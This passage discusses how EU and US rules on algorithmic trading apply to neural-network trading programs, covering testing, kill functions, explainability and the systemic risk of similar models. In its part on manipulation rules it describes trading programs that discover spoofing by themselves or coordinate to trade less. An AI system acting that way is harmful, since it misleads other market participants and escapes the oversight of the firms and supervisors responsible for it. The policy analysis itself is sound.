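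The EU's rules, which have applied since 2018, are more detailed. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it, keep the test environment separate from the live market, and limit the algorithm's orders and positions when it first goes live. Each year the firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must also monitor trading in real time and have a "kill function" that can cancel all outstanding orders at once.

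A neural network can meet most of these duties. The kill function sits outside the network, so it works even if nobody understands the policy. But it cancels orders without selling what the program has already bought, so a market maker may be left with large holdings when prices are falling.

Testing is less conclusive, because firms must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and passing a test can't guarantee this. If the program keeps learning, the policy in use soon differs from the one the firm tested. The EU rules require a review before any material change. The simplest way to comply is to freeze the policy, test it, and treat each retrained policy as a new version.

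The duty to explain is fairly weak. Supervisors can ask a firm to describe its strategy, the strategy's limits and the tests behind it, and compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A firm can describe its program's inputs, reward and limits without knowing why the network placed a particular order. If a supervisor asks why the program made one suspicious trade, the firm may have only a plausible explanation it can't verify.

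Learned coordination also fits poorly into the rules against market manipulation. American law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and that intent is hard to establish if a program discovered the tactic by itself. The EU's definition of manipulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, so a supervisor can rely more on the orders' effect. But speculators who collude by trading less place no misleading orders. If they also have no agreement, competition law probably doesn't apply either.

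Tests of single programs also don't address the risk, raised earlier, that firms with similar models will trade alike. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market that copes well with traders who make unrelated mistakes may not cope with programs that all make the same ones. A supervisor would have to test for this by running several firms' programs in one simulated market, because no firm can run its competitors' confidential code.
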